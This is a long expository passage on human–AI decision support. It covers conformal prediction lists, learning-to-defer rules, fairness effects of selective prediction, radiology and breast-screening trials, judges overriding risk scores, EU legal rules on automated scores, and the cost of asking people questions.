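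Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, build lists for a different reason. When two answers are nearly tied, removing one training example can change which of them the argmax rule picks. Their inflated argmax returns every answer that a small change in the probabilities would put clearly in the lead. With two possible answers, it returns both if their probabilities differ by less than ε/√2, where ε is the size of the change the designer wants to guard against. For ε = 0.1, the limit is about seven percentage points, so a split of 52% to 48% gives both answers, while the Turkish doctor example, at 60% to 40%, still gives only "he".

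Soloff and colleagues prove that two sets of probabilities less than ε apart always produce lists with at least one answer in common. To keep the probabilities steady, they average many copies of the model, each trained on a random part of the data. With two possible answers, 10,000 training examples and copies trained on half of them, removing a random example would produce a completely different list at most about 0.5% of the time. This guarantees that the list is stable, but not that it contains the correct answer, so a model that gives a wrong answer a very high probability will consistently list only that answer.

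### Short lists and long lists

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether lists of varying length help people more than fixed ones. They registered their main analysis in advance and randomly assigned 450 paid participants to one of three tasks and to see either no list, the model's top three answers, or a conformal list, whose length varied. Each combination had 50 people. Both kinds of list had about the same coverage, which the researchers told participants, and neither showed the model's ranking or probabilities.

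In one task, participants saw a photograph for 0.22 seconds and chose which of 20 objects it showed. In another, they chose which of ten emotions a Reddit comment expressed. In the last task, they chose which of ten categories a name in a sentence belonged to.

| Task | Accuracy of the model's top answer | Average length of conformal list | Gain over no list | Gain over top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
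| Objects | 83% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The gains are measured in standard deviations of participants' accuracy, and researchers usually call a gain of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On every task, participants were more accurate with conformal lists than with the model's top three answers. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with the top three. Conformal lists saved a significant amount of time only on the names task.

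People gained most when the list contained a single answer. In a follow-up with new participants, the researchers used a less efficient method that produced longer lists for the emotions task, fewer of them with only one answer, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. The trial is therefore better evidence for showing alternatives only when the model is unsure than for always showing several answers.

On emotions and names, the model's top answer was also right more often than the people who had its lists. On objects, people did better than the model. But for objects that the model often got wrong, such as bandages and buckets, the lists tended to make people less accurate. Every answer was equally common in these tests, so the tests can't show whether lists help people find rare answers.

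Lists are harder to use when there are many more possible answers. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people to label photographs with one of 1,000 labels. They compared four displays: no prediction, the model's top answer, its top ten and a conformal list. Only the top answer and the top ten came with the model's probabilities. Each participant labelled 16 photographs, 12 of which the researchers had degraded with effects such as blur, snow or frost. The data used to set the conformal list's threshold contained no such effects.

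People were right 41% of the time with no prediction, 63% with one answer, 64% with ten and 66% with a conformal list, but these averages combine photographs with very different results. On degraded photographs that were still easy for the model, people were right 90% of the time with one answer, 86% with ten and 80% with the conformal list, although all three displays always contained the right label. On hard, undegraded photographs, people were right 74% of the time when the conformal lists averaged eight labels, but only 53% when they averaged 51. The photographs with long lists were also harder for the model, so length may not explain the whole drop.

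The hard, degraded photographs produced the most varied results:

| Average length of conformal list | No prediction | One answer | Ten answers | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

In the first row, the model's top answer was wrong for every photograph, and people who saw it did worse than people with no help. The list was clearly better than a single automatic answer in this case. In the second row, the list contained the right label for nine in ten photographs, but people did no better with it than without it. They often missed the right answer when it was on the list, as did the passport officers who had to pick from eight lookalikes.

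Zhang and colleagues chose many difficult photographs. Of 25,000 ordinary ones, 56% had a conformal list with at most one label, so users of a real product would see long lists much less often than the participants did. Lists also seem to discourage people from looking further. On the degraded photographs, 48% of the participants with conformal lists always chose a label from the list, while 3% of those who saw one answer always accepted it. People who saw one answer were more likely to search the full set of labels for a better one.

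### Requiring people to choose from the list

When people decide for themselves whether to rely on a model's list, they can ignore a good list or trust a bad one. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tried removing that decision by requiring people to choose from the list. In their experiment, 2,751 people sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories, giving 194,407 answers in total. The strict version enforced this requirement, while a lenient version also let people click "Other" and choose any category.

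Without help, people were right 76% of the time, and the model's top answer was right 85% of the time. People who had to choose from the list were consistently more accurate than people who could answer outside it, across the coverage levels worth using. Apparently, people who had the option chose an answer outside the list too often when the list contained the right one.

The coverage of a strict system has to be chosen well, because a shorter list is easier to choose from but more likely to leave out the right answer. With 120 held-out photographs, only 120 thresholds are possible. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that anyone who finds the right answer on a long list would also find it on a shorter one that still contains it. Under this assumption, one person's response can be used to infer what would have happened under many other thresholds. Testing the middle threshold gives the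 result for about half of the remaining thresholds, so each round of comparison takes about seven tests instead of 120.

Their data support this assumption on average, since people were more accurate with shorter lists unless the photographs were very easy. Nobody can check it for an individual, because a person can see a photograph for the first time only once.

A list can raise average accuracy and still cause new mistakes. Suppose people get 76 cases out of 100 right alone and 84 with a strict list. The list might have prevented 12 mistakes and caused four by leaving out correct answers that people would have chosen. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) developed a way to keep the mistakes a list causes below a limit set by the designer. Using answers from two earlier studies with people,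 they found that reducing this harm also lowers overall accuracy somewhat. A hospital might accept that, particularly if doctors would otherwise have to reject a correct diagnosis they had made.

### Probabilities shown to clinicians

Medical studies have tested displays that give a probability for every possible diagnosis. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared three displays for people judging skin lesions. According to the review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, these showed probabilities for all the diagnoses, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, or pictures of similar lesions. The probabilities for all diagnoses helped more than the pictures. But Tschandl and colleagues also found that faulty AI misled clinicians at every level, including experts, so showing every probability offers little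 protection when the probabilities are bad.

A later study, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, tested a model called PanDerm with 41 clinicians. They classified lesions into seven kinds, with and without seeing the model's probability for each kind. Seeing the probabilities raised their accuracy from 69% to 80% overall, and from 69% to 83% for melanoma. The least skilled clinicians gained 17% and the most skilled 6%.

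The model alone scored 81%, so the clinicians didn't measurably improve on its accuracy. The study compared seeing the full probabilities with having no help, so it's also unclear whether the clinicians would have gained as much from seeing only the top diagnosis.

### Unequal benefits

A list that helps on average may help some groups more than others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports preregistered trials on three tasks, in which 600 people gave 30,000 answers in total. Participants guessed people's occupations from photographs or short biographies, or identified the emotion in a recorded voice. The trials grouped the people being judged, not the participants. They used four age groups (including "unknown") for the photographs, and women and men for the other two tasks.

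For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of four conditions. People in the first condition got no list. Those in the second got ordinary conformal lists, which had the target coverage of 90% on average but not necessarily for each group of cases. Those in the third got equal-coverage lists, which used a separate threshold for each group of cases so that all would reach 90%. Many researchers had treated equal coverage as the standard of fairness for these lists. People in the fourth condition got lists from a method that fixes the average length over all cases.

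Cresswell and colleagues measured the benefit of a list by dividing the odds of a right answer with it by the odds without it. Equal-coverage lists multiplied the odds by 1.37 for photographs of younger people but by 0.91 for older people, so participants judged older people less accurately with a list than without one. If participants had been right half the time without a list, then with a list they would have been right about 58% of the time for younger people and 48% for older people. Each ratio below is the largest benefit for any group divided by the smallest, so a ratio of 1 means that every group benefited equally.

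| Task | Benefit ratio, ordinary lists | Benefit ratio, equal coverage | Difference in list length, ordinary lists | Difference in list length, equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from photograph | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.75 | 3.16 |
| Occupation from biography | 1.12 | 1.33 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Emotion from voice | 1.01 | 1.28 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

Ordinary lists helped some groups more than others in both occupation tasks, but not in the voice task. Equalizing coverage, so that lists contain the right answer equally often for each group, increased the inequality in all three tasks. When a model is less accurate for one group, its ordinary lists miss the right answer more often for that group. Raising that group's coverage without changing the model requires adding answers to its lists. The lists for the easier group get shorter, and more of them contain a single answer. People choose better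 from short lists, so the easier group gains most.

The evidence is weaker for individual age groups than for the overall pattern. The photographs included few older people, and some of the group results could be due to chance. The largest ratio between any two groups also exaggerates inequality when the data are noisy. But equal-coverage lists did worse than ordinary lists on three separate tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

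Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing either the average list length or the share of single-answer lists across groups. Both measures were closely related to equal benefits in their data. They did not run a trial that deliberately equalized lengths, and one of their results counts against relying on length alone. In the biography task, the method with a fixed average length gave women and men lists whose average lengths differed by only 0.01 answers, but the benefit ratio was 1.34, slightly worse than with equal coverage.

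Making the lists equally long for both groups also has drawbacks. Shortening the harder group's lists leaves out more right answers, and lengthening the easier group's lists makes them less useful without helping anyone else. A model that is equally accurate for both groups would avoid this choice, but designers can't always get one.

### Choosing within the list

Hullman and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a conformal list doesn't indicate how to choose among its answers. If a list contains melanoma and psoriasis, a doctor can't tell from the list whether their probabilities are 90% and 10% or nearly equal.

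A calibrated probability leads directly to a decision, as with the campaign's leaflets. If missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the doctor should refer anyone whose probability of melanoma is above about 5%. A list with the 30% cutoff from the animal example would leave out a melanoma with a probability of 20%, although the doctor should clearly refer that patient. The list can have exactly the promised coverage and still be wrong for this decision, because its cutoff doesn't depend on how bad each mistake is.

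Hullman and colleagues describe several ways people might use a list, which can lead to different choices. Suppose a doctor starts with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for conditions A, B and C, then sees a list with 95% coverage that contains only B and C. A doctor who assigns 95% to the list and keeps the original ratio of B to C would give B 63%, C 32% and A 5%. One who treats the listed conditions as equally likely and rules out A would give B and C 50% each. The correct probabilities depend on how often each condition was the right one when the same list appeared before, which the doctor doesn't know.

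Someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome has a clearer rule. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that such a person, knowing only the list, should choose the action whose worst result across the listed answers is least bad. A doctor following this rule would refer every patient whose list included melanoma. That caution suits some medical decisions but makes little sense for labeling photographs.

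In principle, calibrated probabilities are more useful than a list, but they are harder to get. The amount of data needed to fully calibrate a model grows exponentially with the number of possible answers, while conformal prediction can guarantee average coverage with a modest set of held-out cases. Probabilities can also mislead an expert who has information the model lacks, such as how a patient's skin looked last month. Hullman and colleagues expect automation to give the best decisions when the expert has no such information. That expectation fits the PanDerm result and two of the three tasks in the first trial by Cresswell and colleagues.

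The experiments don't settle which display people use better. Zhang and colleagues showed probabilities with the top ten answers but not with the conformal lists, so their comparison changed two things at once. They suggest the probabilities may explain why people did better with ten answers than with conformal lists on easy, degraded photographs. A designer could add probabilities to a conformal list, which would remove much of this objection to conformal lists if the probabilities were reasonably calibrated. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) argues that conformal methods have had limited practical impact because people usually want a prediction to help them make a decision, and a guarantee about the list doesn't control how good that decision will be.

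### When the user knows what they mean

All of these experiments measure accuracy on questions with one right answer, which participants had to work out. Someone translating "o bir doktor" about their own doctor already knows whether to choose "he" or "she", so the finding that a model alone can match or beat people who choose from a list doesn't apply to them.

The results on length may also not carry over fully. Checking whether "he" or "she" is right takes far less thought than deciding which of 30 labels fits a blurred photograph. Comparing several answers from a chatbot could be harder than either task, because the experiments used short labels, while a reader given three paragraphs must first work out how they differ.

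Requiring users to choose from the model's list would be a mistake when they know what they mean. The requirement worked in the photograph experiment because people who rejected the list were often wrong. But someone using a translation tool who rejects both "he" and "she" may be writing about a person who uses "they", and a menu with no way to type another answer would force the user to choose a pronoun they know is wrong.

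## Trials and field records of passing uncertain cases to a human

When users know no more than the model does, a system can defer to someone better placed to decide. Online platforms such as Facebook moderate posts this way. Software filters out posts that are easy to recognize as inappropriate, and human moderators screen the rest.

### Which cases to pass on

The oldest deferral rule looks only at the model. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed a classifier that could refuse to answer at a fixed cost. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs c, then answering with a top probability of p costs 1 − p on average. The classifier should therefore answer whenever

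p ≥ 1 − c

If a refusal is a fifth as bad as an error, the confidence cutoff is 80%. This threshold rule can make the remaining answers much more accurate. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) report in *GLiDE* how it works with their own decision model, which is of the kind that Havinga audited. The last column below follows from their other figures.

| Lowest probability accepted | Share of questions answered | Accuracy on those | Accuracy the model would have had on the rest |
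|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.5% | |
| 50% | 91% | 86.2% | about 35% |
| 70% | 76% | 92.0% | about 48% |
| 80% | 68% | 95.0% | about 53% |
| 90% | 56% | 97.4% | about 61% |

At a cutoff of 90%, people would have to answer 44% of the questions, and the model would have got about 61% of those right. Overall accuracy would fall from 81.5% to about 76.5% if the people were right half the time, and rise to about 94% if they were right 90% of the time. Chow's rule doesn't account for this difference because it applies the same penalty to every refusal, whoever takes over.

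In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced Chow's fixed penalty for passing a case to a human with the human's expected error on that case. They give the example of a model that often misses melanomas without pigment. A threshold rule would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor misses them even more often, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. They call their method learning to defer, and prove that Chow's approach is the special case in which the human does equally well on every case.

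Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when all errors are equally bad and asking the human costs nothing. The system should defer when

max over y of Pr(Y = y | x) ≤ Pr(M = Y | x)

where M is the human's answer. The left side is the model's chance of being right about this case, and the right side is the human's. Suppose a clinic's software and its doctor have these chances of a correct diagnosis:

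| Case | Software | Doctor | Threshold rule at 80% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 95% | 90% | Software decides | Software |
| Melanoma without pigment | 60% | 50% | Doctor decides | Software |
| Rash the doctor has watched develop | 85% | 97% | Software decides | Doctor |

The threshold rule gets the last two cases wrong. With the rash, the model is fairly sure but should still defer, because the doctor has information that isn't in the photograph.

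In practice nobody knows the doctor's chance of being right about a new case, so a developer has to estimate it from past decisions. One way is to train a second model to predict when the doctor will be right, then compare its estimate with the first model's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag instead train a single model that treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For each training example, they reward the model for giving probability to the correct answer, and they also reward it for giving probability to "defer" if the human got that example right. In symbols, the training loss is

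−log p(correct answer) − 1[human was right] × log p(defer)

where the bracket is 1 if the human was right and 0 otherwise. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the probability of "defer" ends up proportional to the human's chance of being right, and the other probabilities end up proportional to the chances of each answer. Choosing the largest output then follows the best rule.

Training everything together also lets a small model specialize. If the human handles one group of cases perfectly, the model can use its limited capacity on the others. In simulations with two such groups, a version of the method tuned for this was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the approach with two separate models.

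The gain was smaller in a test closer to real use. Mozannar and Sontag used real people's answers to simulate a person labelling small photographs. The simulated person was right 95.2% of the time alone. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time and left the person only about half of the photographs to label. Later research, including *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), extends deferral to several experts, which can be people or other models.

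### Confident mistakes that nobody reviews

A threshold rule sends a case to a human only if the model's confidence is low. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied what happens when a model makes errors on one group with high confidence. One task was detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, and these may be the patients nobody has diagnosed yet.

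A made-up example with 1,000 patients shows how this can look like success:

| | Fluid but no tube | Everyone else | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy if the model always answers | 40% | 90% | 85% |
| Patients above the confidence cutoff | 60 | 720 | 780 |
| Correct answers among those | 20 | 700 | 720 |
| Accuracy above the cutoff | 33% | 97% | 92% |

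Overall accuracy rises by seven points while accuracy for the group most in need falls by seven. A doctor reviews 40 of the 100 patients, but 40 others get a confident wrong answer that no doctor checks.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. A threshold rule removes the cases with margins near zero. When a group's margins form a symmetrical bell curve, removing these cases raises the share of right answers among the rest if the model is right about more than half of the group. It lowers that share if the model is right about less than half, because most of the curve then lies below zero. The researchers prove this for a broad family of symmetrical curves.

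Researchers tested models on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text. As the models declined more cases, average accuracy on the cases they answered improved in all five collections. But in a task about hair color in celebrity photographs, accuracy fell for the group that already had the lowest accuracy. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy improved for every group, but unequally. When the model declined half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the group with the next lowest.

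Calibrating the model within each group, not just across the whole population, would prevent the drop in accuracy, because confident answers would then be right more often in every group. Jones and colleagues had more success with a training method that minimizes the error of whichever group is doing worst. Declining uncertain cases then improved accuracy for every group, though small gaps remained. The method requires a group label for each training example, which developers often don't have.

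Later work has more often confirmed the conflict between accuracy and fairness than resolved it. The benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that declining uncertain cases reduced errors, but methods that never declined did best on five of its six measures of fairness. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes abandoning confidence cutoffs. Its method declines only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible answers for a subgroup, so it doesn't decline more often just because a group is small. However, a small group may still get an automatic answer based on little evidence, with no warning of how little there is.

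Deferring to a fair human reviewer can still produce unfair results. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on tweets that might contain hate speech or offensive language, measuring how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the model alone and 0.03 for a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on both kinds. When the system sent each tweet to whichever of the two seemed more likely to be right, the gap grew to 0.449. With a moderator who made more mistakes on the other tweets, the combined system's gap was 0.151. An auditor who tested the model and the moderator separately would not have predicted either result, so auditors need to test the whole system together.

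### Assisting radiologists or dividing the work

Most hospitals that use AI to read scans show its predictions to a radiologist, who makes the decision. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is better than giving each case to the radiologist or the software alone. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked with and without the software's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history, such as lab results and the treating doctor's notes. Few chest conditions have a definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

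The software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The radiologists moved their estimates toward the software's, which improved their accuracy when the software was very confident and reduced it when the software was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the software did not have, made them more accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes best explained this pattern. The radiologists gave the software's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated it as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four. The odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, so the chance is now 50%. If the radiologist then counts the software's output based on the same shadow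 as new evidence, and multiplies the odds by four again, they become 4:1 and the chance appears to be 80%.

The researchers then calculated the best way to assign each case, given how the radiologists had actually behaved. For most patients, the best choice was either the software alone or the radiologist alone. Radiologists using the software were rarely the best choice, but they would have been for many more patients if they had combined the information correctly, so better training could change the conclusion. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for separate roles for AI and radiologists in an editorial in *Radiology*, a journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

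The calculation assumes that radiologists would read a case assigned to them alone just as they read cases without AI in the experiment. This is a weak point, because in a real service they would know that the software had analyzed the scan and passed it on.

### How clinicians respond when the software defers

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease or any combination of these. They made a separate decision about whether to treat each condition.

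Every clinician first handled three patients without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each clinician to see either all of a model's predictions for six more patients or only some of them. For the second group, the software hid every wrong prediction and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. It also hid a few correct predictions, about 11% of all those hidden. The table covers only the conditions whose predictions the software would hide from the second group.

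| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated for a condition they didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients not treated for a condition they had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the bad predictions stopped clinicians from giving more unnecessary treatment, but they still missed as many necessary treatments as when they saw those predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. Every clinician had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Another possible reason is that the conditions still on the screen came to mind more easily.

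An earlier experiment on deferral in wildlife conservation, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), was more encouraging. According to Jabbour and colleagues, it found that deferral could reduce the harm from inaccurate AI. Participants saw either the whole prediction or none of it, so they could not misread a partial display.

The harm may also fade with experience. When the model deferred, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work, but by only two points among those who had. However, the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly. The overall drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, though the rise in missed treatments probably wasn't.

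The experiment favored deferral in one respect, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system has to guess which of its predictions are wrong, and would show some of the wrong ones. The results count against the common practice of testing deferral methods on people's past answers and assuming those answers would stay the same. A system trained to predict when a doctor is right will also overestimate doctors' accuracy if they become less accurate once it defers to them.

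### Screening trials and hospital records

The strongest evidence on sharing work between software and radiologists comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one where software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

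The new procedure reduced the number of readings by 44%. It found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and raised few extra false alarms. The extra cancers could have been harmless, so the main measure was how many cancers appeared between screening rounds. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial met its goal, which was only to show that the new procedure was not meaningfully worse.

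A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial did not test full deferral. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the marks and how much from allocating their time better. It does show that using a risk score to decide how much human attention a case gets need not make patients worse off.

Records from ordinary hospital work show how radiologists' reliance on software changes over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results at first but only 12% by the second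 year.

These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, so they can't show whether the radiologists had learned when to trust the software or had stopped checking it as carefully. But a deferral rule based on how they behaved in the first month would have been out of date by the second year, so developers need to keep collecting human decisions after a system goes into use.

### When officials override a risk score

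Judges, loan officers and social workers often receive a risk score that they may override. This resembles deferral, except that the human chooses which cases to take over. *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?* (Khan, 2023) cites a survey of Virginia judges in which about 5% said they relied mainly on the scores, 38% said they relied on their own judgment alone, and 54% said they gave the two equal weight.

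People who can override a model can catch errors that it cannot detect. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied child-welfare workers who decided which reports of maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault had made the software display some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families, which probably helped them notice that something was wrong.

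*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of bail judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Giving every judge the same freedom to override therefore wastes the skill of a few and exposes defendants to the errors of the rest. Mozannar and Sontag's rule would treat the two groups differently, but a court would find it hard to let only some judges override the algorithm.

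Overrides can also differ by group. Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants at moderate risk. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed this difference.

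Khan shows that a more accurate score can make this kind of bias worse. In his model, an official refuses a loan if the predicted risk of default is above a cutoff, but mentally adds some risk for minority applicants. Suppose the cutoff is 50%, the official adds 10 points, and a white applicant and a minority applicant both have a true risk of 45%. Both should get the loan, but the minority applicant's risk looks like 55% to the official.

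If the predictions have a typical error of 20 points, the official refuses the minority applicant 60% of the time and the white applicant 40% of the time. If the typical error falls to 5 points, the official refuses them 84% and 16% of the time, respectively, and the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 68. The official is no more biased than before, but a prediction error is now less likely to spare the minority applicant a refusal.

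These applicants are close to the cutoff, where bias matters most. Khan finds that discrimination across all applicants can rise or fall, depending on how many people are in this position. Khan also assumes that officials don't adjust to the better predictions. That may hold for the first months after a new system arrives, but it is less plausible after years of feedback. Even so, if discrimination grows after an agency adopts a new algorithm, the algorithm isn't necessarily biased.

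### Models that say they don't know

A language model can decline to answer even when no person is available to take over. Allahyar and colleagues distinguish this from deferral, which is a rule the customer applies to the finished probabilities, with a cutoff the customer can change at any time. Declining is a behavior the model learns. They trained GLiDE to choose "I don't know" on factual questions that an earlier version of the model had not been confident about. A customer can combine the two by accepting "I don't know" when the model chooses it and passing any other low-probability answer to a person.

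How well a cutoff works depends on the probabilities behind it, which can be less reliable on some subjects. GLiDE's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points on language tasks and 7.5 on knowledge questions. A single cutoff for both would therefore give the customer a less dependable error rate on knowledge questions, where people most need a warning.

Leading chatbots differ widely in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and, among those a model doesn't answer correctly, calculates the share where it guessed instead of declining. In November 2026 the figure was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11% and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, respectively. The settings differed somewhat, with the OpenAI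 and Anthropic models running at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort.

Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses at 59% of the rest, giving about 30 wrong answers and declining about 20 times. The second guesses at 4%, giving two wrong answers and declining 48 times. The second model is much more useful to someone who can't check the answers, because 50 of its 52 answers are right, compared with 50 of about 80 for the first.

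The measure leaves out how many questions a model answers correctly, so a model could score a perfect 0% by declining everything. It also doesn't show what happens after a model declines. Someone with a reference book nearby can look up the answer in a minute, but someone with no other source is left without one. Declining also doesn't help with an ambiguous sentence such as "o bir doktor", because a translator that replies "I don't know" leaves out the useful fact that both "he" and "she" are possible.

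### The legal status of a score

European data protection law restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect them. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The court rejected the argument, made by companies that produce scores, that only their customers make decisions. Accepting it would have left a gap in applicants' legal protection, since the lender may not know how the agency calculated the score and the agency could say that it had decided nothing.

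Under this ruling, whether a score is restricted depends on how much it determines the outcome, and a person's sign-off alone does not exempt it. The same test would probably apply differently to the radiologists who rejected 12% of positive results and to the judges who said they relied mainly on their own judgment.

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, including credit-scoring software, to design them for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. This requirement was set to apply to uses such as credit scoring from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

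Deferral can also create legal problems. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses it under the UK's Equality Act 2010. A lender's model is often less certain about groups with short or patchy credit histories. If it withholds uncertain predictions, members of those groups will more often wait for a manual review and depend on the judgment of whichever loan officer gets their file. This could amount to unlawful discrimination even though the same cutoff applies to everyone. The loan officer may also be no more accurate than the model, since repayment can't be observed in advance.

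Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the prediction with a yellow flag that warns of uncertainty. They think this is easier to defend in law because everyone's case gets the same information, though they say it is unclear whether it leads to better decisions. The radiology experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does, because the software's predictions made radiologists less accurate when it was uncertain, even though they could see that uncertainty from the probabilities. A flag might make people more careful than a number does, but a lender would need to test that on its own staff before relying on it.

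## What asking people costs

Asking a person takes up their time even when the automatic answer would have been right. If the person always knows the right answer, a system should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the probability of the top answer, L is the cost of a mistake and c is the cost of a question. This is Chow's cutoff with both costs written out. If a mistake costs 10 and a question costs 2.5, a question pays for itself once the top answer has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. The table applies the rule to the campaign's 1,000 voters.

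| Voters | Probability of being Black | Chance that the argmax label is wrong | Cost per voter of using the label | Cost per voter of asking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10% | 10% | 1 | 2.5 | Use the label |
| 300 | 40% | 40% | 4 | 2.5 | Ask |
| 100 | 80% | 20% | 2 | 2.5 | Use the label |

The campaign should ask only the 300 voters at 60/40. If it asks nobody, it can expect 200 mistakes, which would cost 2,000. Asking those 300 would cost 750 and leave 80 expected mistakes, which would cost 800, for a total of 1,550. Asking all 1,000 voters would cost 2,500, more than asking none.

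The questions also cut the undercount of Black voters from 160 to 40. The remaining 40 come from wrong labels among the voters who were not questioned, where 60 labelled "not Black" are Black and 20 labelled "Black" are not. To close the gap, the campaign could question 400 of the 600 voters with a 10% chance of being Black and expect to find 40 more Black voters. Those questions would cost 1,000 and prevent mistakes worth 400, a net cost of 15 for each voter added to the count. Under the rule, the campaign would not ask these questions, because the rule values each mistake separately and adds no penalty when most mistakes run in the same direction. A campaign that cares about the count has to set that penalty itself.

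People make mistakes too. If the person gives a wrong answer with probability e, the system should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c + e × L

For the 300 voters this means 4 > 2.5 + 10e, so asking is worthwhile only if fewer than 15% of the answers are wrong. Voters stating their own race would easily meet that standard, but a campaign worker guessing from a photograph might not. Some questions fail because hardly anyone can answer them. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of questions in software projects, gives the example "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" Other questions, such as "Can you provide more details?", are easy to answer but may not produce a useful reply.

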